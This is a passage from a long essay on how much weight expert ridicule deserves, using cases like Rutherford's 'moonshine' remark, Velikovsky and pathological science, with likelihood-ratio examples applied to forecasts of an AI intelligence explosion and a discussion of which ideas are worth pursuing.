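Time magazine reported that Richard Woolley, an expert astronomer, called space travel "utter bilge" when he became Britain's Astronomer Royal in 1956. The first satellite went up the next year. Woolley told Time that he did not think anyone would ever put up enough money, and that astronomers would learn more if the same amount were spent on good telescopes, but people usually quote him as though he had said space travel was impossible. He was badly wrong about the money, but the Moon landings did not refute his remark about telescopes, because it is a value judgement.

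The most famous case is the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who said in a speech at Leicester on 11 September 1933 that people who hoped to get power from transforming atoms were talking "moonshine". Reports differ on whether he qualified this claim. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote him as speaking of "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". If he said that, he was right. In New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported without qualification that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. Today in Science History gives a third wording, in which energy from breaking down the atom is "a very poor kind of thing", and a New York headline that began "Atom Powered World Absurd".

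Rutherford had a good reason for saying it. His colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had recently split lithium by firing protons at it, and each split released about 17 million electronvolts. But only about one proton in 100 million hit its target usefully. Even if each proton needed only 20,000 electronvolts, the energy spent per success would be

100,000,000 × 20,000 = 2 trillion electronvolts,

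which is more than 100,000 times what came back. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, therefore calls the remark "perfectly reasonable" in context and compares the idea to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN. In January 1936 Rutherford himself said in a public lecture that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if only someone could produce them in quantity without spending much energy.

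The same post reports that the historian John Jenkin has suggested Rutherford privately took atomic energy seriously and played it down to delay a terrible weapon. Some evidence supports this, since around 1930 Rutherford told Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. But if he had been trying to hide the prospect, he presumably would not have named the most promising route in a public lecture. He had also once told an old friend in private that he slept soundly, because if atoms could be set off, it would have happened long ago on a planet this old.

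Quoting Rutherford alone also gives a false picture of what experts believed, since people who want a story about foolish experts will naturally pick the one who sounded most foolish. Badash and colleagues describe three decades of argument before the speech. The chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth a storehouse of explosives in 1903, and in 1922 the mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky thought atomic energy was inevitable. When the Associated Press asked American scientists about Rutherford's remark, three agreed with him and two did not, including Ernest Lawrence, who said that it was "purely a matter of marksmanship".

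### The ideas nobody puts on the list

The larger problem with the argument is that people choose cases in which the mocked idea turned out to be right. They remember Goddard because rockets work. Carl Sagan pointed out that people laughed at Columbus, Fulton and the Wright brothers, but "they also laughed at Bozo the Clown", so ridicule alone doesn't show that an idea is right.

Plenty of mocked ideas failed. In the late nineteenth century John Keely raised money for a motor that was supposed to run on a mysterious force in the ether. After his death, investigators found equipment for compressed air under his workshop. In the 1950s Norman Dean claimed to have built a machine that produced thrust without expelling anything. Physicists correctly objected that this would break the law of action and reaction, an objection The New York Times had wrongly made to Goddard's work. Two chemists announced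 cold fusion in 1989, and many physicists soon ridiculed it. It has not produced a working power source.

Physicists also dismissed some nuclear ideas that were wrong. After the moonshine speech, the physicist Leo Szilard went to Rutherford with a two-stage scheme for a chain reaction, a process in which each event sets off the next. Particles from radioactive atoms would knock out protons, which would then split lithium. Rutherford rightly rejected the scheme because he knew that far too few particles would hit anything, and Szilard told a friend that he had been "thrown out of Rutherford's office". In 1939, physicists also correctly dismissed the fear that fission might blow up the whole world, which one of them called "eyewash".

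To find out what mockery shows, someone would have to count the failures as well as the successes. They might take every dated technological prediction in a fixed set of journals and magazines from, say, 1900 to 1950. One group of readers would record which predictions experts mocked at the time, without knowing how they turned out, and another group would judge the outcomes without knowing who had laughed. They would also need the predictions that nobody mocked, for comparison. The results might look like this, in invented numbers:

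| | Came true | Did not come true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts mocked it | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Experts did not mock it | 240 | 360 | 600 |

Suppose experts mocked 20 of 260 true predictions, about 8%, and 380 of 740 false ones, about 51%. The likelihood ratio would be 0.15, which would make mockery fairly strong evidence against a prediction. An author could still fill a chapter with twenty accurate, embarrassing quotations about the true predictions. But the same twenty quotations would exist if experts had mocked only five of the false predictions, and then mockery would be evidence for a prediction.

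A list of successes could still be used to estimate how often experts fail to foresee real breakthroughs. AI Impacts, for example, has collected technological advances that broke sharply with earlier trends, choosing them for the size of the jump rather than for having proved anyone wrong. Because such a list contains no failures, it can't be used to estimate how often mocked ideas turn out to be breakthroughs.

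### The dispute over the atom

Two writers on the dangers of AI, the philosopher Toby Ord and Yudkowsky, make prominent use of the nuclear cases. Ord writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that when eminent scientists confidently reject a technology, we should become sceptical of it but not "bet our lives against it", because their record is not good enough. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in a 2017 essay. Both mention Rutherford, the physicist Enrico Fermi and the Wright brothers. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, largely agrees with their conclusions but argues that these cases support them less clearly than Ord and Yudkowsky suggest.

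Ord writes that Rutherford made his remark one night in 1933 and that Szilard discovered the idea of the chain reaction "the very next morning". The timing is doubtful, as Ord partly concedes in a footnote. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an article on the website of a book about AI risk, places the discovery at a London street crossing in September. Szilard recalled walking through London that autumn, thinking about Rutherford's statement. Badash and colleagues write that Szilard first took the scheme without neutrons to Rutherford, and they think the cool reception may have led him to consider neutrons. If that order is right, he did not have the idea the next morning.

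Aird adds that Rutherford's remark provoked Szilard, so it's less surprising that the breakthrough came soon afterwards. A commenter replied that this supports Ord, since Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his scorn would inspire the discovery. The commenter has a point, but we can learn little about the usual quality of expert judgement from a forecast that failed because it provoked someone.

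Later events support Ord better than the legend does, because even Szilard, who had believed in the chain reaction for five years, was giving up on it just as it became feasible. He had wrongly hoped to use beryllium and later indium, and he still had no element that would sustain a reaction. In late December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent. That same month, two chemists in Berlin had found that uranium struck by neutrons produces barium, the first sign that its nucleus was splitting. When Szilard learned of this in January, he cabled London to disregard his letter.

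The evidence for Fermi's case is a conversation in early 1939 that Szilard retold in *Reminiscences* (1968). Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him to explain, he said that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and when Rabi asked what that meant, he said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Ord's main text includes only the "remote possibility" and leaves the number to a footnote. According to Badash and colleagues, "Nuts!" was Fermi's answer to Szilard's proposal that physicists keep their results secret, so he was partly objecting to a drastic precaution.

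Aird points out that Fermi's 10% estimate could still have been right, since things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The outcome does count a little against him. If we compare the theory that his 10% forecasts come true 10% of the time with the theory that they come true half the time, a single success favours the second by five to one. But that calculation assumes that someone picked the forecast without knowing how it turned out, and people tell this story because the chain reaction worked. Fermi also changed his mind quickly. By March, experiments showed that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and in December 1942 he ran the first reactor. Another commenter made the stronger complaint that anyone who heard only "remote possibility" would have been badly misled, whatever number Fermi had in mind.

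The Wright story has a weaker source. In 1908, Wilbur Wright told a French audience that he had said to his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. Aird suggests that Wilbur may have misremembered or embellished the remark, or may only have been venting his frustration when he made it. We have no sign that he ever offered it publicly as a forecast.

Aird then points out that people who go looking for mistaken experts will find four good stories whether experts are right 99% of the time or 1% of the time, so finding four is almost no evidence about which is true. He also wonders whether writers keep returning to the same murky cases because clear ones are hard to find, but the history of fission suggests they aren't. A few years before Rutherford's speech, the physicist Robert Millikan declared that "man is powerless to do any titanic physical damage", because the elements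 able to release energy by disintegrating make up less than one percent of all matter. Even one percent of the earth's crust is an enormous amount, and he had ignored fusion. In January 1936 Niels Bohr told the Royal Danish Academy that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal of using their energy seemed to become. He was serious and knew as much about the subject as anyone alive, yet physicists discovered fission within three years.

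These examples are also selected. They still support Ord's conclusion, which requires only that confident experts are sometimes badly wrong about things that matter, and one good case would show that. But they don't show that experts are usually wrong about new technology, or that their ridicule is no evidence about the Singularity. Expert rejection can be good evidence even without a refutation.

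### If every future is strange

Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who writes about the long-term future, has a different reply to people who find the Singularity absurd. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), he argues that the alternatives are strange too. If our descendants, human or digital, will one day settle much of the galaxy, then we live at an extraordinary moment, whether they start this century, in a thousand years or even in a hundred thousand. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so such delays are tiny by comparison. The remaining view is that they will never settle it. Karnofsky finds that strange as well, since one would have to be confident that a species whose technology has advanced so far so fast will never get that far.

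Nor can things simply go on as they are. In a companion essay, *This Can't Go On* (2021), he considers an economy that grows by 2% a year, which sounds modest. After 8,200 years it would be larger by a factor of

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰.

The galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so if the economy kept growing at its current rate for 8,200 years, each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. People have been farming for longer than that. Growth must therefore eventually slow down or end in a collapse, though it might speed up first.

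This weakens one form of the absurdity objection. The objection that a galactic future would make our own time too special gives no reason to prefer a slower version in which settlement begins in a thousand years, because that version would also make our time special.

Even if every forecast of the far future is strange, some are stranger than others. A future in which growth fades over several centuries and people stay near the sun sounds much less absurd to most readers than one in which machines fill the galaxy. Karnofsky can reply that the first future only sounds dull, and that we have no right to be sure of it. That is a good reply to someone who is certain, but it gives no reason to think the dull future is less likely than the exciting one. Some philosophers would add that if a theory places us among the very first of an enormous number of people, that is a reason to doubt it, though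 others reject this reasoning.

The argument also provides very little evidence about dates. Growth at 2% a year becomes impossible over thousands of years, but between 2026 and 2045 it would make the economy only about 46% larger, which is not strange. So someone can accept every step of Karnofsky's argument and still find Kurzweil's 2045 date absurd. They would find it harder to accept the argument and still call Chalmers's version absurd, since that version sets no date.

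## When experts may reject an idea without refuting it

Researchers reject most strange ideas without finding the mistake in them, because finding a mistake can take weeks and strange ideas arrive faster than anyone can check them. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi defended this practice, although he had more reason than most people to resent it.

In 1914 Polanyi proposed a theory of adsorption, the process by which gas molecules collect on a solid surface. He thought the surface attracts molecules from some distance, so they can pile up in several layers. Most chemists came to prefer the theory of Irving Langmuir, an American at General Electric, who held that the molecules form a single layer. Polanyi defended his theory in Berlin before Albert Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber. He did not persuade them, because no force then known to physicists seemed able to attract molecules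 in the way he described. Around 1930 Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain such a force, and Polanyi turned out to be right about the attraction.

Polanyi looked back on the affair in the journal *Science* in 1963. In a passage that Jones reproduces in *Orthodoxy and Dissent*, Polanyi insists that science needs an orthodoxy that permits "only a limited degree of dissent", and that dissenters run grave risks. He wanted scientists to admit this, but he did not ask them to be more tolerant. He was attacking the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had credited the triumphs of science to "the substitution of observation and inference for authority".

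Polanyi meant the authority of a network of specialists whose fields overlap. He knew this network could suppress good ideas, according to an account of his views from Mars Hill Audio. Physicists took eleven years to fully accept the quantum theory that Max Planck discovered in 1900. Polanyi thought science had to accept that risk because nothing else would keep cranks out.

He was probably right that scientists need some way of turning ideas away, but he did not estimate how often they turn away good ones. His own case is little help in estimating this. We know about it only because he stayed in science long enough to be vindicated, and a chemist whose career had ended over a true idea would probably not have been writing in *Science* fifty years later.

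### A rejection that was right

Immanuel Velikovsky's book *Worlds in Collision* (1950) is a good test of Polanyi's view, because scientists rejected it immediately and behaved badly, but were right about the planets. The historian Steven Shapin tells the story in the London Review of Books, in a review of Michael Gordin's *The Pseudoscience Wars*.

Velikovsky was a psychiatrist who read ancient myths as disguised memories of real events. He concluded that around 1500 BC a comet broke off from Jupiter, briefly stopped the Earth's rotation, dropped petroleum and edible carbohydrates on the ground, and became the planet Venus. He also claimed that Mars later came close to the Earth, and that the year grew from 360 days to 365¼. His book was an American bestseller for months.

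Astronomers did not have to study Egyptian or Choctaw legends to reject this. *Immanuel Velikovsky*, a page from the physics department at Carleton University, explains that Velikovsky's solar system does not conserve energy or momentum. The Earth's rotation carries about 2 × 10²⁹ joules of energy, roughly sixty times what it would take to boil away the oceans. Something would have had to absorb this energy without the heat killing everyone, and then give it back. Velikovsky appealed to electromagnetic forces, but those obey the same conservation laws.

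So the critics had a reason to reject his conclusion. They knew his reading of the myths must have gone wrong somewhere, though they did not know exactly where, just as David Lewis knew that any proof that nothing moves must contain a mistake. Shapin thinks scientists usually judge ideas like this by comparing them with what they already know, not by applying formal rules of method. When someone asked Einstein how scientists could tell by inspection whether an unorthodox idea was brilliant or barmy, he replied, "There is no objective test." Shapin adds that scientists would never accomplish anything if they gave every apparently crazy idea careful consideration.

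Velikovsky's supporters pointed out that he had made specific predictions, such as the temperature of Venus and radio signals from Jupiter, and that some of these seemed to come true. The Carleton page includes a tally in which conventional astronomy does "marginally worse". But Venus is hot because its thick atmosphere traps heat, an explanation that doesn't require a wandering comet. A theory that needs the conservation laws to fail is so improbable at the outset that a few successful predictions cannot make it credible, especially when its supporters choose which predictions to count.

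The other reply was that Velikovsky's theory explained why scientists were so hostile. He thought the catastrophes had traumatised humanity into a "collective amnesia", so people would be furious with anyone who reminded them. But scientists would also have been furious about a bestseller that was nonsense. Their anger was about equally likely whether he was right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1 and it was little evidence for his theory.

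The scientists went much further than disbelieving him. They threatened to boycott the textbooks of his publisher, Macmillan, which gave up the book and dismissed its editor. Harlow Shapley, who directed Harvard's observatory, wrote in January 1950 that publication "must cut me off from the Macmillan Company". In September he called it "utterly false" that the observatory had been linked to attempts to stop the book. A museum scientist who had praised the book and planned a planetarium show about it lost his job and never held another scientific post. Einstein thought the book was crazy, but that pressing a publisher to suppress it was evil. The writer Isaac Asimov called the suppression "not only immoral, but a blunder".

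Polanyi's argument does not justify any of this. Journal editors have to turn papers away because space is limited, but nobody needs to stop the public from buying a book. The boycott also let Velikovsky compare himself to Galileo, which would have been harder if astronomers had published half a page about energy and then ignored him.

Shapin suggests a rough way to spot ideas of this kind. People who expect others to call them pseudoscientists tend to make an elaborate show of scientific virtue, praising open-mindedness and demanding that critics examine every anomaly. He calls this "hyperscience" and thinks it should make us suspicious. It probably should a little, but people with a true idea and a bad reputation also have a reason to show how scientific they are, so hyperscience is fairly weak evidence against an idea.

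The Singularity is harder to reject than Velikovsky's comet. The intelligence explosion Chalmers describes violates no known physical law, so a critic who finds it implausible has less reason to be confident than the astronomers had.

### Arguments whose flaw one cannot find

Lewis used his reply against proofs that motion or time is unreal, conclusions that hardly anyone believes. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Jeremy Fantl, a philosopher at the University of Calgary, extends it to disputed questions in politics, religion and science. For Fantl, you are open-minded towards an argument only if you are willing to become less confident of your own view should you spend time on the argument, find every step compelling and be unable to find a flaw. He thinks we often should not be open-minded in this sense.

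Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, sets out his reasoning in three steps:

1. You can sometimes know that a controversial claim is true even though you cannot fault an argument against it. You might know that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy, for example, and still be unable to answer a clever conspiracy theorist.
2. If you know something, you should do whatever it gives you a decisive reason to do. If you know that a glass contains petrol, you should not drink from it.
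3. That an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to let it make you more confident of its conclusion.

If you know that a conclusion is false, you also know that any argument for it is misleading, and so you should disregard the argument. Philosophers usually treat this result as a paradox, because it seems to allow people to ignore all evidence against anything they know. Fantl accepts the result, but he admits that much depends on whether you really know the conclusion is false, and he offers little advice on how to tell.

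Fantl's best point is about why people can still know something after failing to find a flaw in an argument against it. People who know no statistics will find a bad statistical argument about as convincing as a good one, so when they fail to find a flaw, they learn almost nothing about whether there is one. Fantl concludes that amateurs who understand the basis of their own belief are sometimes better protected from misleading arguments than experts are. Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether amateurs have this advantage. One worry is that someone who cannot assess the arguments on a subject may also be bad at telling whether they know anything about it.

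If Fantl is right, though, his argument gives experts the weakest grounds for rejecting an idea they cannot refute when it falls within their own expertise. An AI researcher who cannot find a mistake in an argument about algorithms should be more troubled than a historian who cannot find one.

Fantl's argument is also difficult to use against the Singularity because it requires knowledge that the conclusion is false, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that there will never be an intelligence explosion. He allows that a feeling of obviousness can amount to knowledge, partly because it may sum up a lifetime of experience. This is plausible for his example of psychic powers, since people have had many chances to notice whether anyone can read minds, but they have much less experience to tell them what machines will be able to do in fifty years. A sceptic might reasonably think the Singularity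 very unlikely, but Fantl's argument does not allow people to disregard arguments for things they only think unlikely.

Someone who knows that a claim is false may still have reasons to discuss it. In *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, McCormick argues that when false beliefs are spreading, we have good reason to engage with at least some of the believers to change their minds. Fantl agrees that this can work, but he thinks it is difficult to do without either hiding your motives or being condescending. He expects that the friend in her example, who has fallen for an online conspiracy theory, would want you to answer the evidence point by point. An expert writing in public has much less of this difficulty, because they can openly say that they think the claim is false and explain why.

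### When disbelief goes wrong

Langmuir, whose theory had beaten Polanyi's, also studied how scientists come to believe in things that do not exist. *Pathological Science* (Langmuir, 1968) describes honest researchers who fooled themselves. Langmuir never published this work himself, and the text is a colleague's transcript of a poor recording of a 1953 talk. One of his cases is the N-ray, a supposed new kind of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot announced in 1903. Blondlot spread the rays with a prism and measured where they fell. An American visitor, Robert Wood, secretly removed the prism in the dark, and Blondlot kept getting the same measurements.

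The Skeptic's Dictionary entry *pathological science* summarises the typical case. The effect is barely observable and its cause barely detectable, yet supporters claim to measure the effect with great accuracy. They offer fantastic theories, answer criticism with ad hoc excuses, and are the only people who can reproduce the results.

The physicist Brian Josephson, a Nobel laureate, thought that scientists were misusing this list. In a 2004 talk to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, he described the opposite failure, which people now call pathological disbelief. He complained that critics apply Langmuir's criteria blindly to dismiss a claim without examining the evidence, and that they concentrate on denouncing it, often without knowing the research, instead of asking whether it is true. His main example was cold fusion, the claim that atomic nuclei can fuse at ordinary temperatures. *Pathological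 Science*, a teaching page from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, shows what annoyed him. It names N-rays as Langmuir's textbook case and adds that "one could as easily use" cold fusion.

Josephson was right about the list, because a real effect may also be near the limit of detection when someone first notices it, so this symptom does little to separate real effects from imaginary ones. He was also right that when only some laboratories find an effect, they may just be better at creating the right conditions. But supporters of an imaginary effect can give that explanation indefinitely. The explanation is more believable if supporters specify the conditions in advance and outsiders who follow their instructions then get the effect.

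He also disliked the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, because critics can keep raising the standard as the evidence comes in. They can avoid this by stating beforehand how much evidence they would need. For example, someone who thinks a claim is 2% likely gives it odds of 1 to 49. To raise their estimate to 50%, they would need evidence that is 49 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false.

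Josephson's examples are less convincing than his general points. He said that most scientists simply dismissed Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift despite overwhelming evidence. But many geologists did examine the theory, and although they were wrong to reject drift, they correctly objected that the forces Wegener proposed were far too weak to move continents. Josephson also expected that reviewers appointed by the US Department of Energy would "almost inevitably conclude" that cold fusion worked if they looked at some of the research. When they reported later that year, about two-thirds of them did not find the evidence for nuclear reactions conclusive.

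Langmuir's list of symptoms is of little use for judging the Singularity, because he wrote it for laboratory effects and a forecast has no faint signal to measure. Only two of the symptoms, fantastic theories and ad hoc excuses, also apply to forecasts. A forecaster who postponed the date after every miss, with a new explanation each time, would be making ad hoc excuses.

### How much a rejection is worth

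Experts clearly can reject true ideas as well as false ones, so it would help to know how much their rejection should lower our confidence. Suppose that 2% of the radical claims in some field are true. Experts mock 90% of the false ones and 60% of the true ones. The likelihood ratio of their mockery is

0.60 / 0.90 = 2/3.

Now suppose that they examine the arguments instead. They still reject 90% of the false claims, but only 15% of the true ones, and the ratio is

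0.15 / 0.90 = 1/6.

Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 49 by each ratio gives odds of 2 to 147 after mockery and 1 to 294 after an examined rejection. In probabilities, mockery lowers 2% only to about 1.3%, while rejection after examination lowers it to about 0.3%. The same invented numbers look like this for 10,000 claims:

| | True claims (of 200) | False claims (of 9,800) | Share that are true |
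|---|---|---|---|
| Experts mock the claim | 120 | 8,820 | 1.3% |
| Experts examine and reject it | 30 | 8,820 | 0.3% |
| Experts examine and do not reject it | 170 | 980 | 15% |

The mockers are right about nearly 99% of the claims they mock, but we learn very little from their mockery because we already expected 98% of all the claims to be false. They catch exactly as many false claims as the examiners do, so the two ratios differ only because the two groups treat true claims differently. A long record of exposing nonsense therefore does not show that someone's rejection is strong evidence that a claim is false.

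Examining arguments also helps experts find the few ideas that deserve more work, because claims that survive examination are true about 15% of the time. But examination is slow, which is Polanyi's case for authority. If each claim takes a week, an expert will spend about a year examining claims for every true one that comes along.

It therefore matters a great deal whether the experts examined the claim. They need not have read everything its supporters wrote, since a few lines about energy were enough to reject Velikovsky's theory. But they should be able to say which part they considered and what is wrong with it.

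It also matters whether experts would have rejected the claim even if it were true. If they would reject 90% of true claims as well as 90% of false ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and we can ignore their verdict. This could happen if agreeing would damage their careers, or if they reject an idea mainly to mark it or its supporters as outside science, which is called boundary-work. One way to check is to look for radical ideas they have accepted. Enrico Fermi, for example, at first thought a nuclear chain reaction unlikely but went on to build the first reactor, so evidence apparently could change his mind.

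The number of experts who reject a claim matters only to the extent that they judge it independently. If two experts examine the claim separately and reject it, their ratios multiply to 1/36, and a probability of 2% falls to about 0.06%. If the second merely trusts the first, the probability stays at 0.3%. Mockery can add up in the same way, and five independent mockers would count for slightly more than one expert who examined the argument. But people tend to laugh at what their colleagues laugh at, so a thousand mockers might count for little more than one. Even careful experts influence one another, as members of the panel of AI researchers that doubted an intelligence explosion in 2009 presumably did.

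Finally, the experts need to know about the part of the claim they reject. For AI forecasts, it is surprisingly hard to say who has that knowledge.

### Who is an expert on the future of AI?

People usually ask AI researchers whether AI will transform society. But a researcher who understands today's systems may know little about how technology develops over a century. Fisher and Severini argue that forecasts of this kind depend on three questions outside technical expertise:

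- Can people build a non-biological intelligence, and would they recognise it if they did?
- Over what period can anyone usefully predict technology?
- Will innovation speed up, continue steadily or stagnate?

They think believers carry the heavier burden, because anyone who expects human-level AI soon must hold that it is possible, that past trends are a good guide to the future, and that progress will stay exponential. This is too demanding, because progress could slow a good deal and still produce human-level AI eventually. Even a forecast that it will arrive within twenty years would not need exponential growth if engineers were already close. The burden they describe fits Kurzweil, whose argument rests on a law of history, much better than Chalmers.

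Sceptics rely on views of history too. The forecaster Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's long-standing opponent, thinks growth under competition follows an S-curve and levels off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of people. Fisher and Severini report that use in the United States has since reached about 92%. Modis had warned that his figure was only notional, but the miss shows that forecasts of a trend flattening can also be wrong.

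Fisher and Severini go too far when they say that these questions are not open to scientific proof. No experiment could settle them all, but researchers can gather evidence about some of them. Fisher and Severini cite a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. If so, the world has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep progress steady. Judging whether machines could supply that effort faster than new ideas get harder to find requires knowledge of both AI and economics. An expert in either field who rejects the Singularity may therefore be relying on a claim from the other, as a computer scientist does when arguing that ideas are running out.

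Fisher and Severini want far more political theorists and philosophers of history, science and technology to join the debate, and they partly blame universities for its poor quality. Scholars in the fields best placed to study long-run technological change have often dismissed such questions, especially when people in the technology industry raised them. If most historians have never examined the argument for the Singularity, their low opinion of it should count for about as much as mockery, however much they know about history.

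## Worth studying is not the same as worth believing

Someone can think a claim is probably false and still want people to study it. A doctor who tests for a rare and dangerous disease usually expects a negative result, but the test costs little and missing the disease could kill the patient. A computer scientist might likewise give the intelligence explosion a 2% chance and think a few people should study it. Colleagues who laugh at her for believing in the Singularity have misunderstood her.

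The philosopher Larry Laudan drew this distinction in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). Scientists accept a theory when they treat it as if it were true, and they pursue it when they work on it. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) quotes the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who says this work includes stating the idea precisely, applying it to new areas, drawing out its consequences and testing them. It does not include believing the idea, or even thinking it probable. Philosophers call an idea that deserves this work "pursuitworthy".

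According to *What Should We Do in Science?*, a blog post about pursuitworthiness, Laudan noted that every new research tradition starts out less acceptable than its rivals. If scientists worked only on theories they already accepted, they would never develop a new one far enough to find out whether it was better. Niels Bohr, for example, did not think his 1913 model of the atom was very likely to be true. Nyrup (2017) reports in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning* that Bohr still hoped it would help physicists learn how electrons are arranged. An idea can also be true without being worth pursuing. An exact count of the leaves on one oak tree would be true, but it would not be worth a botanist's time.

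People often argue about whether an idea is worth studying while appearing to argue about whether it is worth believing, or the reverse. In *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, Lichtenstein (2021) looks at cases from astronomy, geology and genetics in which scientists seemed to disagree about which theory was currently the best. He thinks they disagreed more about which theory would do best later, or which addressed the most important questions. Arguments about the Singularity may work the same way. Dennett and Chalmers could agree on how likely it is and still disagree about whether anyone should spend time on it, since Dennett's main complaint was that it draws attention away from a nearer danger.

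Both believers and mockers can confuse whether a forecast is worth studying with whether it is worth believing. Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and inquisitive reasons*, lists reasons for pursuing a theory, such as that it is testable, comes with a useful analogy or suggests new experiments. These need not be evidence that the theory is true, so a believer cannot cite them to show that the Singularity is coming. Likewise, a mocker who shows that the Singularity is improbable has not yet shown that studying it would be a waste of time.

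### The economy of research

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce worked out much of this a century before Laudan. Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* describes his short 1879 note as the first known use of modern economic techniques on a problem about knowledge. Peirce asked how much effort a scientist should spend making a result more exact, and defined the benefit of research as its usefulness minus its cost.

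Peirce later applied the same thinking to hypotheses. A physicist who sees something odd in the laboratory could blame the positions of the planets, an invisible genie, or a magic word that the dowager empress of China said a year earlier. Such explanations are easy to invent, but checking them takes time and money, so the physicist has to choose which to check. If a man claimed that he could turn lead into gold, Peirce would tell him, "My dear sir, I haven't time to make gold." Checking the claim would probably take more time and money than it was worth, which is a reason to ignore the man but does not refute him.

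Peirce, however, thought an improbable hypothesis was sometimes a good one to test. If a quick experiment could show that it was false, he recommended doing the experiment early to rule it out. He compared research to the game of twenty questions, in which a good question narrows the possibilities whether the answer is yes or no. Because most hypotheses fail, he also advised scientists to think about what they would have left when one did.

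Nyrup turned these remarks into a mathematical model. Suppose a researcher has no settled view of a hypothesis. After studying it, she may accept it, reject it or remain undecided, and the hypothesis may be true or false, which gives six possible outcomes. She gains if she accepts a true hypothesis or rejects a false one, loses if she gets it wrong, and gains nothing if she remains undecided. The value of the study is the average of these gains and losses, weighted by their probabilities.

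Take the hypothesis that each improvement in AI makes the next one easier, and give it a 10% chance. Let correctly accepting it be worth 10 units, correctly rejecting it 2 units, and either mistake −10. If the hypothesis is true, say that study has a 50% chance of establishing it and a 5% chance of wrongly refuting it. If it is false, study has a 60% chance of showing that and a 5% chance of wrongly supporting it. The study is then worth

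0.1 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.05 × 10) + 0.9 × (0.6 × 2 − 0.05 × 10) = 0.45 + 0.63 = 1.08 units.

More than half of this comes from the chance of showing that the hypothesis is false, even though showing that is worth only a fifth as much as showing that it is true. Now suppose the hypothesis is much harder to establish, so that if it is true, the study has only a 10% chance of showing it. The study is then worth 0.68 units. If the researcher lowers their estimate of the hypothesis's probability from 10% to 5%, the value rises slightly, to 0.69. So Peirce was right that a hypothesis can be more worth testing because it is improbable.

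The model also explains why confident sceptics see no point in the subject. Someone who has rejected the Singularity and is certain of being right cannot improve that view by studying it, and might be misled. But a sceptic who admits some chance of being wrong could gain from looking for a mistake. Nyrup does not expect scientists to do these calculations, and warns that their precision can mislead. He also leaves costs out of the basic model because it is hard to put a monetary value on knowledge. He suggests instead that researchers start with a fixed budget and look for the most valuable set of hypotheses they can study with it.

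### Signs of promise

Since researchers can rarely estimate these quantities, they need signs of promise that are easier to observe. Laudan proposed using the rate at which a theory solves problems. The Singularity did badly by this standard for decades. Good was an eminent academic, but Chalmers says Good's 1965 article went largely unappreciated at the time, and few academics followed it up.

But a slow rate of progress may only mean that hardly anyone is working on the theory. Duerr and Fischer give the example of general relativity, which flourished for about a decade after 1915, stagnated until the mid-1950s and then revived. Physicists who required steady progress would have given up on it during the quiet years. Counting results per researcher instead is unreliable when there are only a handful of researchers. Laudan's standard is especially unfair to mocked ideas, because mockery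 keeps researchers away and the lack of results then seems to justify the mockery.

Other philosophers look at fertility, an idea's capacity to lead to new questions and results. Lichtenstein explains that Ernan McMullin separated the fertility a theory has already shown from promise that nobody has tested yet. The Singularity has already shown some fertility in philosophy, where Chalmers uses it to ask what intelligence is, how it relates to values, and whether a person could survive being copied onto a computer. Raising questions is a weak test, though, since vampire fiction can also raise questions about personal identity. The idea would be more impressive if it led to measurements. It does suggest some, such as how much sooner engineers finish a chip design when software does part of the work, and whether that saving grows with each generation of software.

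Whitt, another philosopher, requires an idea to be conceptually viable as well as empirically fertile. Kurzweil's version does poorly on viability because there is no agreed measure of a "year of progress". Chalmers defines superintelligence as being at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. This makes sense only if mice, people and machines can be placed on one scale of intelligence, which he admits someone might deny. But an unclear idea can still deserve work, because clarifying it is part of pursuing it, and its lack of clarity is a bad sign only if nobody can say how to begin.

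Šešelja and Straßer propose judging whether an idea is worth studying by its potential coherence. They ask whether it could eventually become explanatory and coherent, even if it isn't yet, and whether it comes with a plan for further research. They also want science to keep alternatives in reserve in case an accepted theory fails. An intelligence explosion could fit with physics and with the biological view that the brain is a machine whose parts obey laws. It fits less well with the finding by Bloom and colleagues that research productivity keeps falling, but that conflict is a good subject for research. Governments that plan for steady growth might also want an alternative in reserve.

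The philosopher Jamie Shaw has a doubt about all such standards, and *What Should We Do in Science?* traces it to Paul Feyerabend. We judge an idea's promise by what we know now, but a really new idea may change what we know. Galileo's research hardly fitted the accepted knowledge of his day, yet in hindsight it was extremely worthwhile. Perhaps we can only tell afterwards which ideas deserved work. An economist might reject the intelligence explosion because it conflicts with two centuries of growth figures, but if it happened, those figures would no longer be a good guide.

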